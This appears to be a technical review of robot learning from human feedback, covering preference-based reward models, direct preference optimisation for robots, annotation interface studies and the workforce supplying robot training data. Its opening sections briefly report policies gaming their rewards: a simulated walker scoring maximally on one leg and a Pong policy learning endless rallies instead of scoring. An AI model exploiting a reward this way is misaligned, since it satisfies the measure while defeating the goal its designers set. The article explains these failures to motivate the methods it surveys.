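# Human feedback for aligning robots: who supplies it and how annotator expertise affects what is learned

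## How a robot learns from human judgement

Methods for robot learning from human feedback train a robot on people's judgements of its behaviour, either instead of or alongside a goal that an engineer has coded. A person watches the robot, live or on video, and picks the better of two attempts, scores an attempt, takes over the controls, or shows how to do the job. A training program then adjusts the robot's behaviour to fit this feedback. Researchers developed much of the method on simulated robots and video games. It became best known through chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and laboratories now use it on real robot arms that fold clothes, peel vegetables and plug in cables. The person giving feedback, called the annotator, may be an online worker with no knowledge of the task or someone who does it for a living. The choice of annotator matters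 because the robot learns the annotator's mistakes as well as their sense of quality.

### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses, such as camera images and joint positions, into movement commands, often many times a second. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of the robot's states and actions, which an annotator usually sees as a video clip. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a network trained on images and text. They take in a picture of the scene and a written instruction, and output robot actions. Some VLAs output actions as discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words, while others have a separate output stage for continuous movements (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026, *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*).

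A policy can start by copying recordings of people. To improve by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning, it also needs a reward, a number that scores what the robot has just done. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a task like "wipe the table well" has no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem with a similar example, cleaning a table, where the reward has to be some function of the robot's sensors but it isn't clear exactly which. If an engineer rewards the robot for every stain that disappears from the camera image, the robot can get the full reward by pushing the crumbs onto the floor or leaving the cloth on top of the stain.

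More careful engineering of the reward has limits. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, list several criteria for setting a table: the position of the cutlery, the care taken with fragile plates, the speed, and whether the robot points a knife at somebody on the way. Each criterion needs its own measurement and a weight against the others, and some measurements need extra hardware. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, mention earlier projects that fitted accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring. They also trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard benchmark's hand-written reward, and the walker reached the maximum score while walking on one leg.

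### The kinds of feedback

People can tell a robot what they want in several ways, and the differences between them matter for everything that follows.

- A demonstration is a recording of a person performing the task, either directly or by controlling the robot.
- An intervention is a person's takeover or correction while the robot acts by itself.
- A preference label records which of two trajectories an annotator judged better.
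- A rating is a mark for a single trajectory on a fixed scale.
- A success label records only whether the robot completed the task.
- A verbal comment is a judgement in the annotator's own words, such as "too rough with the plate".

Demonstrations give a robot the most detailed guidance, but someone has to be able to do the task with that robot's body. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for teaching behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily perform. Lambert makes the same point about text in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course: people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they could not yet write it themselves.

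Success labels are the easiest feedback to give, but they carry the least information. In the table-setting experiments of Torne and colleagues, policies trained only on success labels put the plates in the right places, but often by dropping them.

Ratings give more information than comparisons, provided that the annotator uses the scale consistently. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robots, comparisons also worked much better as training data, even when a program supplied flawless scores, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that the scores were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither form was consistently better. Ratings are still used where one person can apply a single scale. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, had one expert score each peel as a whole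 and sort every half-second of cutting into one of six thickness categories. They then trained a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements of robot behaviour, to reproduce the resulting numbers.

Verbal comments are the most informative form of feedback and the hardest to turn into training data. As a compromise, Torne and colleagues had annotators name their own criteria, such as speed or hygiene, and then give a preference label for each.

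### The preference loop

Most work with preference labels follows a loop that Christiano and colleagues set out in 2017. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons, but on much simpler problems. The 2017 system had two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acted in a simulator and trained on the reward model's scores. The second cut recordings of the policy's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and sent pairs to a person, who chose one, declared a tie or said the clips could not be compared. The third fitted the reward model to all the choices so far.

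Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically answered a query in three to five seconds. With 700 labels per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. An author labelled two of these tasks because time was short. The system also learned to make a simulated one-legged robot do backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made reward, from 900 queries in under an hour.

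PEBBLE, four years later, made the loop much thriftier, and its steps are a good guide to how the method works.

An untrained policy makes the robot twitch at random, so a person comparing two clips has little basis for choosing between them. PEBBLE therefore has the robot explore before anyone gives feedback. It rewards the policy for novelty, and the reward for a state grows with its distance from similar states the robot has already visited. After 10,000 steps of this, the recordings contain a range of coherent movements.

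The program then pairs clips. Picking pairs at random wastes the annotator's time on comparisons that the reward model can already predict, so PEBBLE usually picks pairs for which the model gives each clip a similar chance of being preferred. This worked better than random picking on a four-legged walking task but made no difference on simpler tasks.

A person watches both one-second clips and chooses. The program stores the choice and refits the reward model to the whole collection.

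Next, the policy trains on the new reward model, the step where PEBBLE differs most from its 2017 predecessor. The earlier system used a learning algorithm that discards old experience, partly because that experience carries scores from an outdated reward model. Lee and colleagues kept all the old experience and rescored every stored step each time the reward model changed.

Finally, the program draws new clips from the improved policy, and the cycle repeats. When Christiano and colleagues skipped this step and gathered all their labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy optimized that part to an absurd degree. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

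PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in simulated walking and running tasks, using 1,400 labels from a synthetic annotator, a program that answers according to that known reward. With human labels, it learned a backflip from 50 queries, and 200 were enough to get the walker to use both legs instead of one. However, the human labels came from the authors, who knew exactly what their algorithm needed, and all the experiments were in simulation.

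Real robots can use the same loop with a different final stage. The algorithms commonly used in 2017 need far more trial runs than a physical arm can perform. Torne and colleagues instead train the policy to imitate every recording, good and bad, with the reward model's score as an extra input. When the policy runs, they set that input to a high score. On four real tasks, their policies averaged 38 percentage points above the next best method, with 20 trials for each method. In simulation, the comparison with plain preference labels was less one-sided. Success rates on an object-sorting task were 84% and 79%, a difference well within the margin of error, but the gap was large on a task that required both speed and the right target.

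### From choices to a reward

The reward model has to turn a pile of choices into numbers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for scoring items by comparing them in pairs. Write R(A) for the total reward over clip A and R(B) for the total over clip B. The probability that the annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[R(A) − R(B)]))

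The probability that an annotator prefers one option to another depends only on the difference in their rewards, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The rationality parameter β expresses how closely the annotator's choices follow the true reward, and when it is zero the annotator chooses either option with equal probability.

When the rewards of two clips differ by 1, an annotator with β = 0.2 chooses the better clip 55% of the time, barely above chance. An annotator with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time. If the rewards differ by 3, the annotator with β = 1 also reaches 95%.

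In the formula, β and the reward difference appear only as a product, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careful annotator who sees a small difference from a careless one who sees a large difference. In practice, most programs set β to 1 for everybody and let the scale of the reward model adjust to fit the choices. This treats all annotators as equally reliable on all clips. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) drop that assumption in *The Expertise Problem* by letting β depend on the annotator and the pair of clips.

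The training program fits the reward model by reducing a measure of its error, for which the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. For each label, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the clip the annotator chose. If the model assigned that clip 73%, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other clip, which had the remaining 27%, the loss would be 1.31. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. The program adds up the losses and adjusts the network to reduce the total.

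The size of the learned difference between two clips' rewards reflects how often annotators agree on which is better. Suppose annotators compare the same two clips 100 times and choose A 73 times. The total loss is smallest when A's reward is 1 higher than B's, because a wider gap would add more loss on the 27 labels favoring B than it removed on the other 73.

This loss penalizes the model heavily when a label contradicts a confident prediction. If an annotator hits the wrong key on a pair where the model is 99.9% sure, that one label adds 6.9 to the loss, as much as 22 ordinary labels at 0.31 each. Christiano and colleagues reduced this penalty by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the pair. No predicted probability can then fall below 5%, which limits the loss on any label to 3.0. This correction helps with accidental errors but not with an annotator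 who consistently prefers the wrong thing.

### Training the policy without a reward model

The reward model is only a means of training the policy, and the policy may find behaviour that the model scores too highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which came from work on language models, removes the need for a reward model. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation for robots.

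RLHF usually trains a policy π to earn a high reward without straying far from a frozen starting version, π_ref. Call the strength of that leash λ (papers often write β for it too, though it is a different quantity from the annotator's rationality). For any reward r, the best policy under this bargain has a known form, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the policy:

r(s, a) = λ·log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + λ·log Z(s)

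Here s is the state, a is an action, and Z(s) is a term that depends on the state alone. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model for two actions from the same state, and Z cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy, its frozen copy and the preference labels:

loss = −log σ(λ·log[π(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)] − λ·log[π(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s)])

The preferred action is a⁺, the rejected one is a⁻, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one without a separate scoring model.

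Because the loss measures only relative probability, it can fall even when both actions become less likely. Suppose the frozen policy gives each of the two actions a probability of 0.30, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.01. With λ at 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.10, which looks like success, but the robot now does something else 89% of the time, and no annotator has judged those other actions. The resulting movement can be implausible and far from both examples. Wu and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the probability of either action moves above or below its value under the frozen policy. With that penalty and some ordinary imitation of the preferred actions, they report the highest success rate among five methods on four two-armed tasks, including USB insertion.

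Z also cancels only when the two actions being compared start from the same state. A language model can answer the same prompt twice, but a robot that has knocked over a cup cannot go back and try another action. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) regard this as a main obstacle to applying the method to VLAs. One way around it is to compare whole trajectories. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the policy's probabilities for every action in each of two recordings and puts the two products into a Bradley-Terry formula. The drawback is that one label then covers hundreds of actions and does not show which of them was at fault.

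Recent work on VLAs mostly gets its comparisons from interventions. In FlowPRO, an operator who sees an error stops the robot and rewinds it to just before the error began. The operator then puts the objects back where they were, guided by the earlier camera image shown in a headset, and steers the arm through the correct movement. The failed stretch becomes the rejected trajectory and the correction becomes the preferred one. Xia and colleagues do not use pairs. They label the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and the human correction as desirable, and they use a loss that accepts unpaired labels. This method depends on how quickly the operator reacts, because a late takeover leaves the actual error outside the ten steps.

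In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a small preference model on human corrections, each paired with what the policy would generate from the same state. They use this model to adjust the policy's actions while the robot runs, without retraining the policy. On four precise insertion tasks with a real arm, average success rose from 69% to 90.5%. Preferences can also come from a model instead of people, as when Wulff and colleagues let a learned scoring model choose the best of several outputs.

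### Where robots differ from chatbots

Annotators answer the same question about robots as about chatbots, and the same formulas process their answers. But an annotator comparing two chatbot replies sees each reply in full, while a video of a robot leaves out information, especially about force. A gripper that holds a glass gently can look identical to one that nearly cracks it. Preference labels based on video therefore cannot carry information about force unless the force has a visible effect. Christiano and colleagues removed the built-in penalty for large motor torques from their simulated robotics tasks because a person watching the clips cannot see torque. Lin and colleagues fed their policy readings from a force sensor behind the knife, but their annotator judged the peel, which showed the effect of that force.

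Video also takes time to watch, whereas a reader can skim a paragraph. Christiano and colleagues found that, beyond a certain minimum, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. At three to five seconds a query, 700 labels take less than an hour. If each clip showed a one-minute attempt at setting a table, and the annotator watched the two clips in turn at normal speed, 700 labels would take more than 23 hours. Shorter clips do not always help, because the annotator may need to see the end to judge whether the robot set the table well. Torne and colleagues reduced the time per label by asking several questions about each pair of videos. For a toast-serving task, they collected over 1,477 judgements from 295 pairs, and each label took about half as long to collect as a single overall preference.

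A bad attempt can also do more damage with a robot than with a chatbot. A chatbot's rejected answer wastes a little computing time, and a company can show its users two candidate answers and record which they pick. A robot has to carry out both attempts before anyone can compare them, and the worse one may break a plate. Lin and colleagues name damage to the object as one reason good recordings of delicate work are scarce, and a gouged potato can't be used for a second try. PEBBLE begins with thousands of steps in which the robot explores by seeking novelty, which is harmless only because the robot and everything around it are simulated.

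## How feedback on robot behaviour is collected

Before collecting preference labels on a robot's movements, someone has to choose the clips, the camera, the wording of the question and the answers an annotator may give. A bad choice in any of these can make the labels unreliable.

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) had twelve people label 36 pairs of recordings, then interviewed them about how they had decided. Each recording showed a simulated arm picking one of six cans off a table and putting it in a bin. The two recordings in a pair played side by side on a plain web page modelled on the one from Christiano and colleagues.

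### Choosing the clips and the camera

The order of the clips matters because annotators work out what they care about while they label. One of the twelve participants decided early on that the robot must not knock a can over, because it probably couldn't grasp the can afterwards. Then he saw the robot push a can down and pick it up anyway, and he changed how he prioritized collisions. His early and late labels follow different standards, but a reward model trains on all of them as if they followed one. Other participants could not tell whether the arm had taken a long path, because they did not know how long its paths usually were.

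Lyu and colleagues therefore grouped their recordings by measured features such as speed, path length and collisions. Their program first shows each person pairs from groups they have not yet seen, so that they see the range of behaviour early. It then favours pairs with few labels, while also taking into account how similar the two clips are and how much previous annotators disagreed about them. PEBBLE instead chooses pairs to help the learner, selecting those for which the reward model's predictions are least certain. This can conflict with helping the annotator. If a prediction is uncertain because the clips are nearly identical, the person will be unsure too, and their answer will be close to random.

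The pool of clips also limits what can be learned from the labels. All 636 recordings in the can dataset show the robot succeeding, so choices between them can show which successes people prefer but give no information about dropped cans.

All twelve participants preferred the front camera, so the main videos use it. Some events are easier to see from other angles, so the finished system switches to an overhead camera when the can comes closest to a table edge, and to another view for collisions. In the interviews, one participant with only the front view had missed a light knock between the can and the table.

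### The question and the permitted answers

When annotators are asked which robot behaviour is better, they have to decide what "better" means. In one study, every participant prioritised either safety or efficiency. One person may therefore prefer that a robot carry an object slowly and carefully while another prefers that it move quickly, without either making a mistake.

Written rules limit how much annotators rely on their own judgement. In *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators marked failures in robot videos produced by generative models, rather than choosing between two clips. They used a codebook of 30 failure types in six groups. Each type has a definition and a rule naming the neighbouring type to use in doubtful cases. For example, a vanished object counts as a disappearance unless something passing in front of it is the better explanation. Such rules work better for questions of fact,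 such as whether a gripper passed through a cup, than for questions of taste, where annotators end up reporting the rule-writer's taste.

The answer buttons need as much care as the question. "Cannot tell" means the video does not show enough to compare the two attempts, while "equal" means the robot did equally well in both, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses that answer to bring the clips' rewards closer together. If the robot's arm hides the cup at the crucial moment and the page offers only "left", "right" and "equal", many annotators will press "equal", and the reward model will learn that the two attempts were equally good. Lyu and colleagues stored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, which leaves no value for "cannot tell". Christiano and colleagues dropped the pairs that a person marked as impossible to compare.

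The codebook in *RoboGaze* deals most explicitly with footage that doesn't show clearly what happened. Three of its 30 event types are for cases that annotators cannot judge from the frames because the outcome is ambiguous, something blocks the view or the image quality is too poor. Annotators used these types for 113 of 1,847 events, or 6%. Without them, annotators would have had to guess or leave the event unlabelled, as if there had been nothing to label.

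### What FARPLS shows the annotator

The finished page still centres on two videos and the preference buttons. It adds buttons for moments that a viewer might miss, including each collision, the can's highest point, the grasp and the release. Clicking one loops that part of the video, and if both clips contain the moment, both loop together. For each clip, the program finds the feature on which that clip is furthest from the average, then charts how the feature is distributed across the dataset and where the two clips fall. This feature may be invisible in the video, such as contact force or estimated power use. A progress bar runs along the bottom. After every ten or so pairs, the program repeats an earlier one and shows praise if the answers match or a suggestion to take a break if they don't.

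Lyu and colleagues tested the page on 42 new people, most of whom knew little about robotics. Each person labelled 105 different pairs and ten repeats. Half used the full page, while the rest had only the videos and the progress bar, with the pairs in random order.

People using the plain page gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time, compared with 89% for people using the full page, a statistically significant difference. People using the full page took longer, about 16 seconds a pair instead of 12, but found the work less boring. Ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly. Neither did confidence, even though in interviews afterwards, 18 of the 21 people who used the plain page said they had not noticed power use, 14 had not noticed contact force and eight had not noticed the can's orientation.

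With ten repeats each, the gain is about one more consistent answer per person. We can roughly estimate the error rate by assuming that there are only two possible answers and that each person slips independently at a fixed rate e. The two answers to a repeated pair then match with probability (1 − e)² + e². The plain page's 79% consistency implies a slip rate of about 12%, and 89% implies about 6%. The training method of Christiano and colleagues allows for 5% of answers being wrong, less than half the estimated rate for the plain page. Some of those slips will have come from pairs that really were close, where the Bradley-Terry model already predicts inconsistent answers.

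Consistency is a weak test of quality, though, because someone who never thinks about contact force will ignore it every time. Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the labels, so nobody knows whether a robot would learn better from them. The full page also changed the order of pairs, the buttons, the charts and the messages all at once, so we can't tell from the study which of these helped.

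### Second opinions and who gave them

Researchers can check whether an annotator is consistent by showing them the same pair twice, or whether two annotators judge by the same standard by showing the pair to both. The annotation procedure in *RoboGaze* relies on second opinions throughout.

Seven annotators with bachelor-level backgrounds in robotics, computer vision or mechanical engineering labelled 914 generated videos of robots handling objects, each 5 to 149 seconds long. Researchers increasingly use such videos in place of recorded demonstrations, so even an error as brief as a hand passing through a cup for a fraction of a second matters. The annotators trained on the rubric for four hours and labelled 30 calibration clips, and a senior reviewer checked their work before the main annotation began. Three became senior annotators because their agreement on the calibration clips was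 above 0.78 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Two annotators then labelled each clip separately. They saw only the video and the robot's instruction, never the name of the model that had generated the video. For every failure they marked the start and end, chose a type, rated the severity from 1 to 5 and wrote a description. A senior annotator merged the two versions under written rules:

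- If only one annotator had marked a failure, the senior watched the clip again and decided.
- If the two marked time spans overlapped by at least 60% of their combined length, they became one event. Otherwise they stayed separate.
- If the severity ratings differed by one point, the senior averaged them. If they differed by more, the senior rated the event afresh.

Minor details in the rules for combining ratings can change the results. When the researchers counted severe failures, they rounded averaged ratings up, so an event that one annotator rated moderate (3) and the other severe (4) counted as severe.

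Agreement on whether a clip contained any failure was 0.74. It fell from 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for those over 80 seconds, which is a reason to keep clips short where the task allows. Annotators agreed more on whether the robot had followed its instruction (0.81) than on physical plausibility (0.63), which includes contact and objects passing through one another. Training annotators cannot make up for details that a single camera does not record. The effect of the four hours of training is unknown because no untrained group labelled the same clips. The figures may also transfer poorly to recordings of real robots, because the clips include failures that cannot occur in such recordings, such as a robot growing a third arm during a task.

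Each stored event includes coded identities for the two annotators and for the senior who merged their work. The codes are easy to keep, and with them a researcher can later discover that one annotator rates everything a point too severely, or give each annotator a separate rationality parameter, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman propose. A dataset that keeps only the merged answers loses any dissenting answer, which may have been correct.

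### Comparing policies on real robots

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements from people who were running the robot themselves, whereas annotators of recorded clips never operate it. It used these judgements to rank policies, but a comparison of two runs on the same task has the same form as a preference label and could also train a reward model.

Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of arm, mounted on a movable table with cameras. When an evaluator requested a test, a central server picked two policies at random and sent only their network addresses, so the evaluator did not know which policies they were. The evaluator arranged some objects, typed an instruction and ran the first policy, then restored the scene as closely as possible and ran the second. They gave each run a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better policy and explained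 the choice in their own words. Atreya and colleagues let each evaluator decide what "better" meant.

The study covered seven policies and 612 comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluators ran and scored the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 runs. The reference ranking ordered the policies by their average progress scores across all these runs. Rankings based on about 100 comparisons came close to it. A conventional test, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy, matched it less well. This result somewhat favours the new method, because its comparisons and the reference ranking came from the same evaluators and tasks.

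Evaluators regularly gave two runs the same score but still preferred one of them, for instance because the robot moved more swiftly or confidently. Forcing evaluators to choose can reveal such differences, but it adds noise when both runs fail in the same way and neither is better.

The plain Bradley-Terry model is a poor fit for such data, since it treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions. Atreya and colleagues extended it by assuming a number of hidden task types:

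P(A over B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τₜ) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τₜ)]

Here θ is a policy's general ability, τₜ is the difficulty of task type t, and νₜ is the probability that a comparison belongs to that type. The term ψ is how much better or worse a policy does on that type than its general ability suggests, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The formula multiplies the chance that A succeeds at the task by the chance that B fails. If a task is hopeless or trivial for both policies, one of those factors is close to zero, so the choice barely affects the ranking. The fitting procedure infers the task types from the choices alone, so nobody has to sort the tasks by hand. This model's ranking was closer to the reference than the plain model's.

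The evaluators are robotics groups with a stake in the outcome. For each comparison they run, they earn a credit for one involving their own policy. The blind procedure makes favouritism harder, although someone who knows how a policy tends to behave might still recognise it. Atreya and colleagues did not test how random or deliberately misleading answers from an evaluator would affect the ranking.

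### Turning comments into rewards

A language model summarises RoboArena's written explanations in reports for researchers. *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, uses comments to train robots. Freelancers from Upwork, an online marketplace, watch a simulated arm and say in their own words what they want changed. Two language models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, turn each comment into a short program that calculates the reward, so researchers don't need to train a reward model on labels.

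GPT-4o first interprets the annotator's comment using images of the last run, simulator data and the earlier requests. For example, one annotator asked whether the robot could start further back, then wrote "no, get it to the center". GPT-4o turned this into a full instruction: the robot had failed to push the ball to the centre of the target, and it should do so while still starting further back.

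GPT-4o then breaks the goal into stages, such as reaching the ball, moving it and placing it, because a robot learns faster if it gets some reward along the way. Next, o1-mini writes the reward code and revises it against a checklist of advice on reward design, producing a new version with each revision. Reinforcement learning trains policies on several of these versions. The annotator watches the results and picks a favourite, which becomes the starting point for the next comment.

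Srivastava and colleagues tested this on 116 comments in 35 sequences. Annotators were more satisfied than before in 86% of cases, and the policies' average success rate was 87%. The success rate can overstate how well the robot followed the comments, because the generated code also defines what counts as success. When a comment used unusual phrasing, the system often returned the old reward almost unchanged, and the robot then succeeded reliably at something the annotator had not asked for.

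The policy that annotators preferred had the highest success rate among the options in only 66% of cases. For example, one annotator wanted the robot to push a ball along the table to a spot beside a bin. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and placed it there. The annotator preferred a policy that pushed the ball weakly, even though it never got the ball to the spot and so had a success rate of zero.

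Errors can also carry over from one round to the next, because the prompt includes the previous reward code and any misreading in it. Some misreadings are easy to correct. One annotator suggested that the robot might "just rotate the ball", and GPT-4o took this to mean rotating it towards the goal. The annotator rated the result 50 out of 100, meaning no better or worse than before. In the next comment, the annotator explained that the ball should spin on the spot, and the new policy scored 100.

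Eureka and Text2Reward, two older systems for writing reward code, did about as well as ROSETTA when a comment only corrected the robot's performance on the same task, but ROSETTA did better when a comment changed the task. However, the comparison allowed each system only one round per comment, and the older two were built to refine a fixed goal over several rounds. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, where the program has access to the position of every object. In a short test on a real arm, with cubes tracked by camera, success rates were 72.5% after the first comment and 80% after the second.

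### What each format asks and how much it tells

A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It provides less if the learner could have guessed the answer. If the reward model already gives clip A a 95% chance of being chosen, the choice provides 0.29 bits on average. Allowing "equal" as a third answer raises the maximum to 1.58 bits.

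A choice between two policies gives at most one bit of information, which is little compared with what a full ranking requires. The seven policies in RoboArena can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so identifying one order takes 12.3 bits, and even an infallible judge would need at least 13 two-way choices to guarantee the right order. RoboArena needed about 100 for a good ranking because people are inconsistent, some policies perform similarly, and random pairing produces many comparisons with a predictable winner.

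Slips reduce the information further. At a slip rate e, a choice between two equally likely answers carries 1 + e·log₂(e) + (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e) bits. With the rates estimated for FARPLS, each label carries about 0.47 bits on the plain page and 0.68 on the full one, a gain of roughly 43%, but takes 39% longer on the full page. By this crude measure, the two pages yield about the same information per hour of annotator time, while the full page yields clearly more per pair of clips. The extra detail is therefore most useful where recordings are scarce, as they are on real robots.

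To compare two clips, an annotator has to remember the first while judging the second, but doesn't need a scale. A rating requires only one clip and can in theory give the learner much more information, up to 6.7 bits for a score from 0 to 100. If a person's scores are reliable only to the nearest 25, though, the scale has just five usable levels and a score carries at most 2.3 bits. Annotators in *RoboGaze* agreed less on severity than on whether a failure had occurred, even with a written rubric and only five levels.

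When giving a comment, a person only has to say what is wrong, and they can request something the robot has never done. One annotator wanted a ball to spin on the spot, which they could not have conveyed by comparing clips of pushes, because comparisons only rank the behaviours shown. Somebody must then watch the robot's new behaviour to check whether the system interpreted the comment correctly. In ROSETTA, the annotator does this by choosing between videos, so the system still depends on comparisons even though it is built on comments.

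When people evaluate a real robot, there is little reason to collect feedback in only one format. An evaluator in RoboArena has to arrange a scene, run two policies and reset the objects in between before answering any questions. Giving a score and a sentence of explanation adds little to that work.

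## Who supplies the data

Most people who earn money from robot training data film themselves doing chores or steer a robot through the same task hundreds of times, and they never judge a robot's behavior. Companies sell the recordings as demonstrations or plain video. Preference labels come from a much smaller group, about which robot companies have disclosed almost nothing.

### Laboratory staff and students

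Published research gives the clearest account of who labels preferences, and the annotators often have ties to the laboratory. For PEBBLE, a method of learning from preferences, Lee and colleagues labelled the clips themselves. For *PAWS* (2026), a newer method, ten people who had not worked on the paper each compared 50 pairs of clips on each of two simulated tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. The page had no option for a tie, so they had to pick one clip from every pair. They took part anonymously and gave no personal data, so nobody can check whether those who knew more about robots chose differently.

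Some projects make students pass a test before they label data. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) is a benchmark on whether a robot's actions are socially appropriate, labelled by bachelor's and master's students familiar with embodied agents. Each candidate judged 20 samples, and the researchers removed everyone whose agreement score was below the group average, a cut-off that excludes some candidates even when the whole group is good. Four of the eight remaining students judged each video, and the researchers left out any action without a strong consensus. Because both the students and the actions were selected for agreement, the benchmark is of little use for measuring how much students disagree about what is socially appropriate.

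In *R2S-Eval* (2026), which uses vision-language models to judge robots, the same three people compared 200 pairs of videos in each of two simulated settings, without knowing which policy produced each video. All three agreed on 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80% in the other, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. However, a third of the pairs showed one success and one failure, which should make agreement easy.

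*RoboGaze* paid its seven annotators more than the local hourly rate for research assistants. Commercial video annotation can pay a good deal less.

### Online crowds

Crowd annotators mostly tag and grade video. In June 2026, OpenTrain AI, a job site for data labelling, listed a video annotation job at $5 to $8 an hour, open to applicants worldwide. A July advertisement offered up to 180 hours a month of work classifying activities and marking objects in household videos used to train VLAs.

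Another job on OpenTrain AI is closer to giving the feedback that trains a reward model. Contributors watch videos of robot arms, identify the key actions and outcomes, and apply detailed grading guidelines. The job also involves quality reviews. Applicants need experience in video annotation or similar work, but they don't need experience in AI.

Labelling for self-driving cars is a partial exception to the rule that crowd work requires no skill in the task. One advertisement offered $18 an hour for labelling short driving videos and required a valid US driver's licence and one to two years of labelling experience. A licence shows that the annotator knows the rules of the road, but it requires far less skill than professional driving.

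### Contractors who film their own chores

A person can record how hands chop a cucumber with a phone strapped to their forehead and no robot present. Companies call this first-person footage egocentric data, and the trade in it grew quickly in 2026. According to *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang's April 2026 report for CNN, the data company Micro1 has about 4,000 contractors in 71 countries, who send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. Each contractor receives headgear, filming instructions and a list of tasks such as cooking, cleaning and pet care, and has to submit at least ten hours a week. The monthly total averages about 40 hours per contractor, or a little over nine a week, which is roughly consistent with that minimum.

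Other companies claim much larger numbers. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports a claim by the startup Memories.ai that its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of a trial version of its gig-work platform. At Micro1's rate per person, that would take about 25,000 contributors. According to the magazine Rest of World, the Chinese retailer JD.com plans to generate 10 million hours over two years with the city of Suqian, and eventually to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers. That target works out to less than 17 hours per person, so either most of them will film very little or JD.com expects to far exceed it.

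Ravi Rajalingam, founder of the annotation company Objectways, told Yang that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. This can reduce pay as well as the size of the dataset. Yang puts hourly wages at $5 to $20, depending on the region, but some companies pay only for footage they accept. According to a job listing on PitchMeAI, Micro1 pays some US contributors $0.21 per minute of approved video, or $12.60 an hour. If Micro1 rejected as much as Objectways does, an hour of filming would earn about $6.30, and the hourly rate would be lower still with setup time included.

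Customers pay more for data from some homes than from others. Rajalingam said that US wages can be three times those in Vietnam or India, and that some of his customers accept the higher wages because they expect to sell their first robots to Americans, whose kitchens and brooms look different. In China, Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in Shandong province, told Rest of World that she films chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan ($3) an hour.

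Software does much of the sorting. Memories.ai uses models built on Cosmos, Nvidia's family of models of the physical world, to caption the footage and label the actions in it. Rick Zhuang, who directs product and engineering for Cosmos, told Shao that human review is still essential when hands move subtly, objects are partly hidden or it is unclear where one action ends and the next begins. These moments also matter most for learning how to handle an object.

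First-person video also doesn't show how hard the hand grips, and developers still have to translate the hand's movements into a robot's. Chinese companies partly address these problems by hiring people to wear sensors while they tighten screws, pick fruit or fold clothes. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* puts their pay at about 20 yuan an hour, or 200 yuan a day.

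### Paid teleoperators

Teleoperators control the robot as it does the task, so their recordings match the robot's own body. At the San Francisco startup Encord, a senior robot pilot named Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day making a pair of mechanical arms pour the same cup of coffee. The Los Angeles Times describes him checking for spills, tipping the coffee back into the pot by hand and starting again. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 per hour for training data, which has to cover the equipment, a mock home and discarded attempts as well as the pilot's wage. OpenTrain AI's *Robot Teleoperator* (2026) offers $30 to $55 an hour for on-site shifts in the United States and requires excellent hand-eye coordination.

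Employers sometimes recruit people for their physical traits as well as their skills. In 2024 Tesla offered up to $48 an hour for people to wear motion-capture suits and headsets to generate data for its humanoid robot Optimus. Applicants had to be between 5 feet 7 and 5 feet 11 inches tall and able to walk for more than seven hours a day, Fortune (2024) reported.

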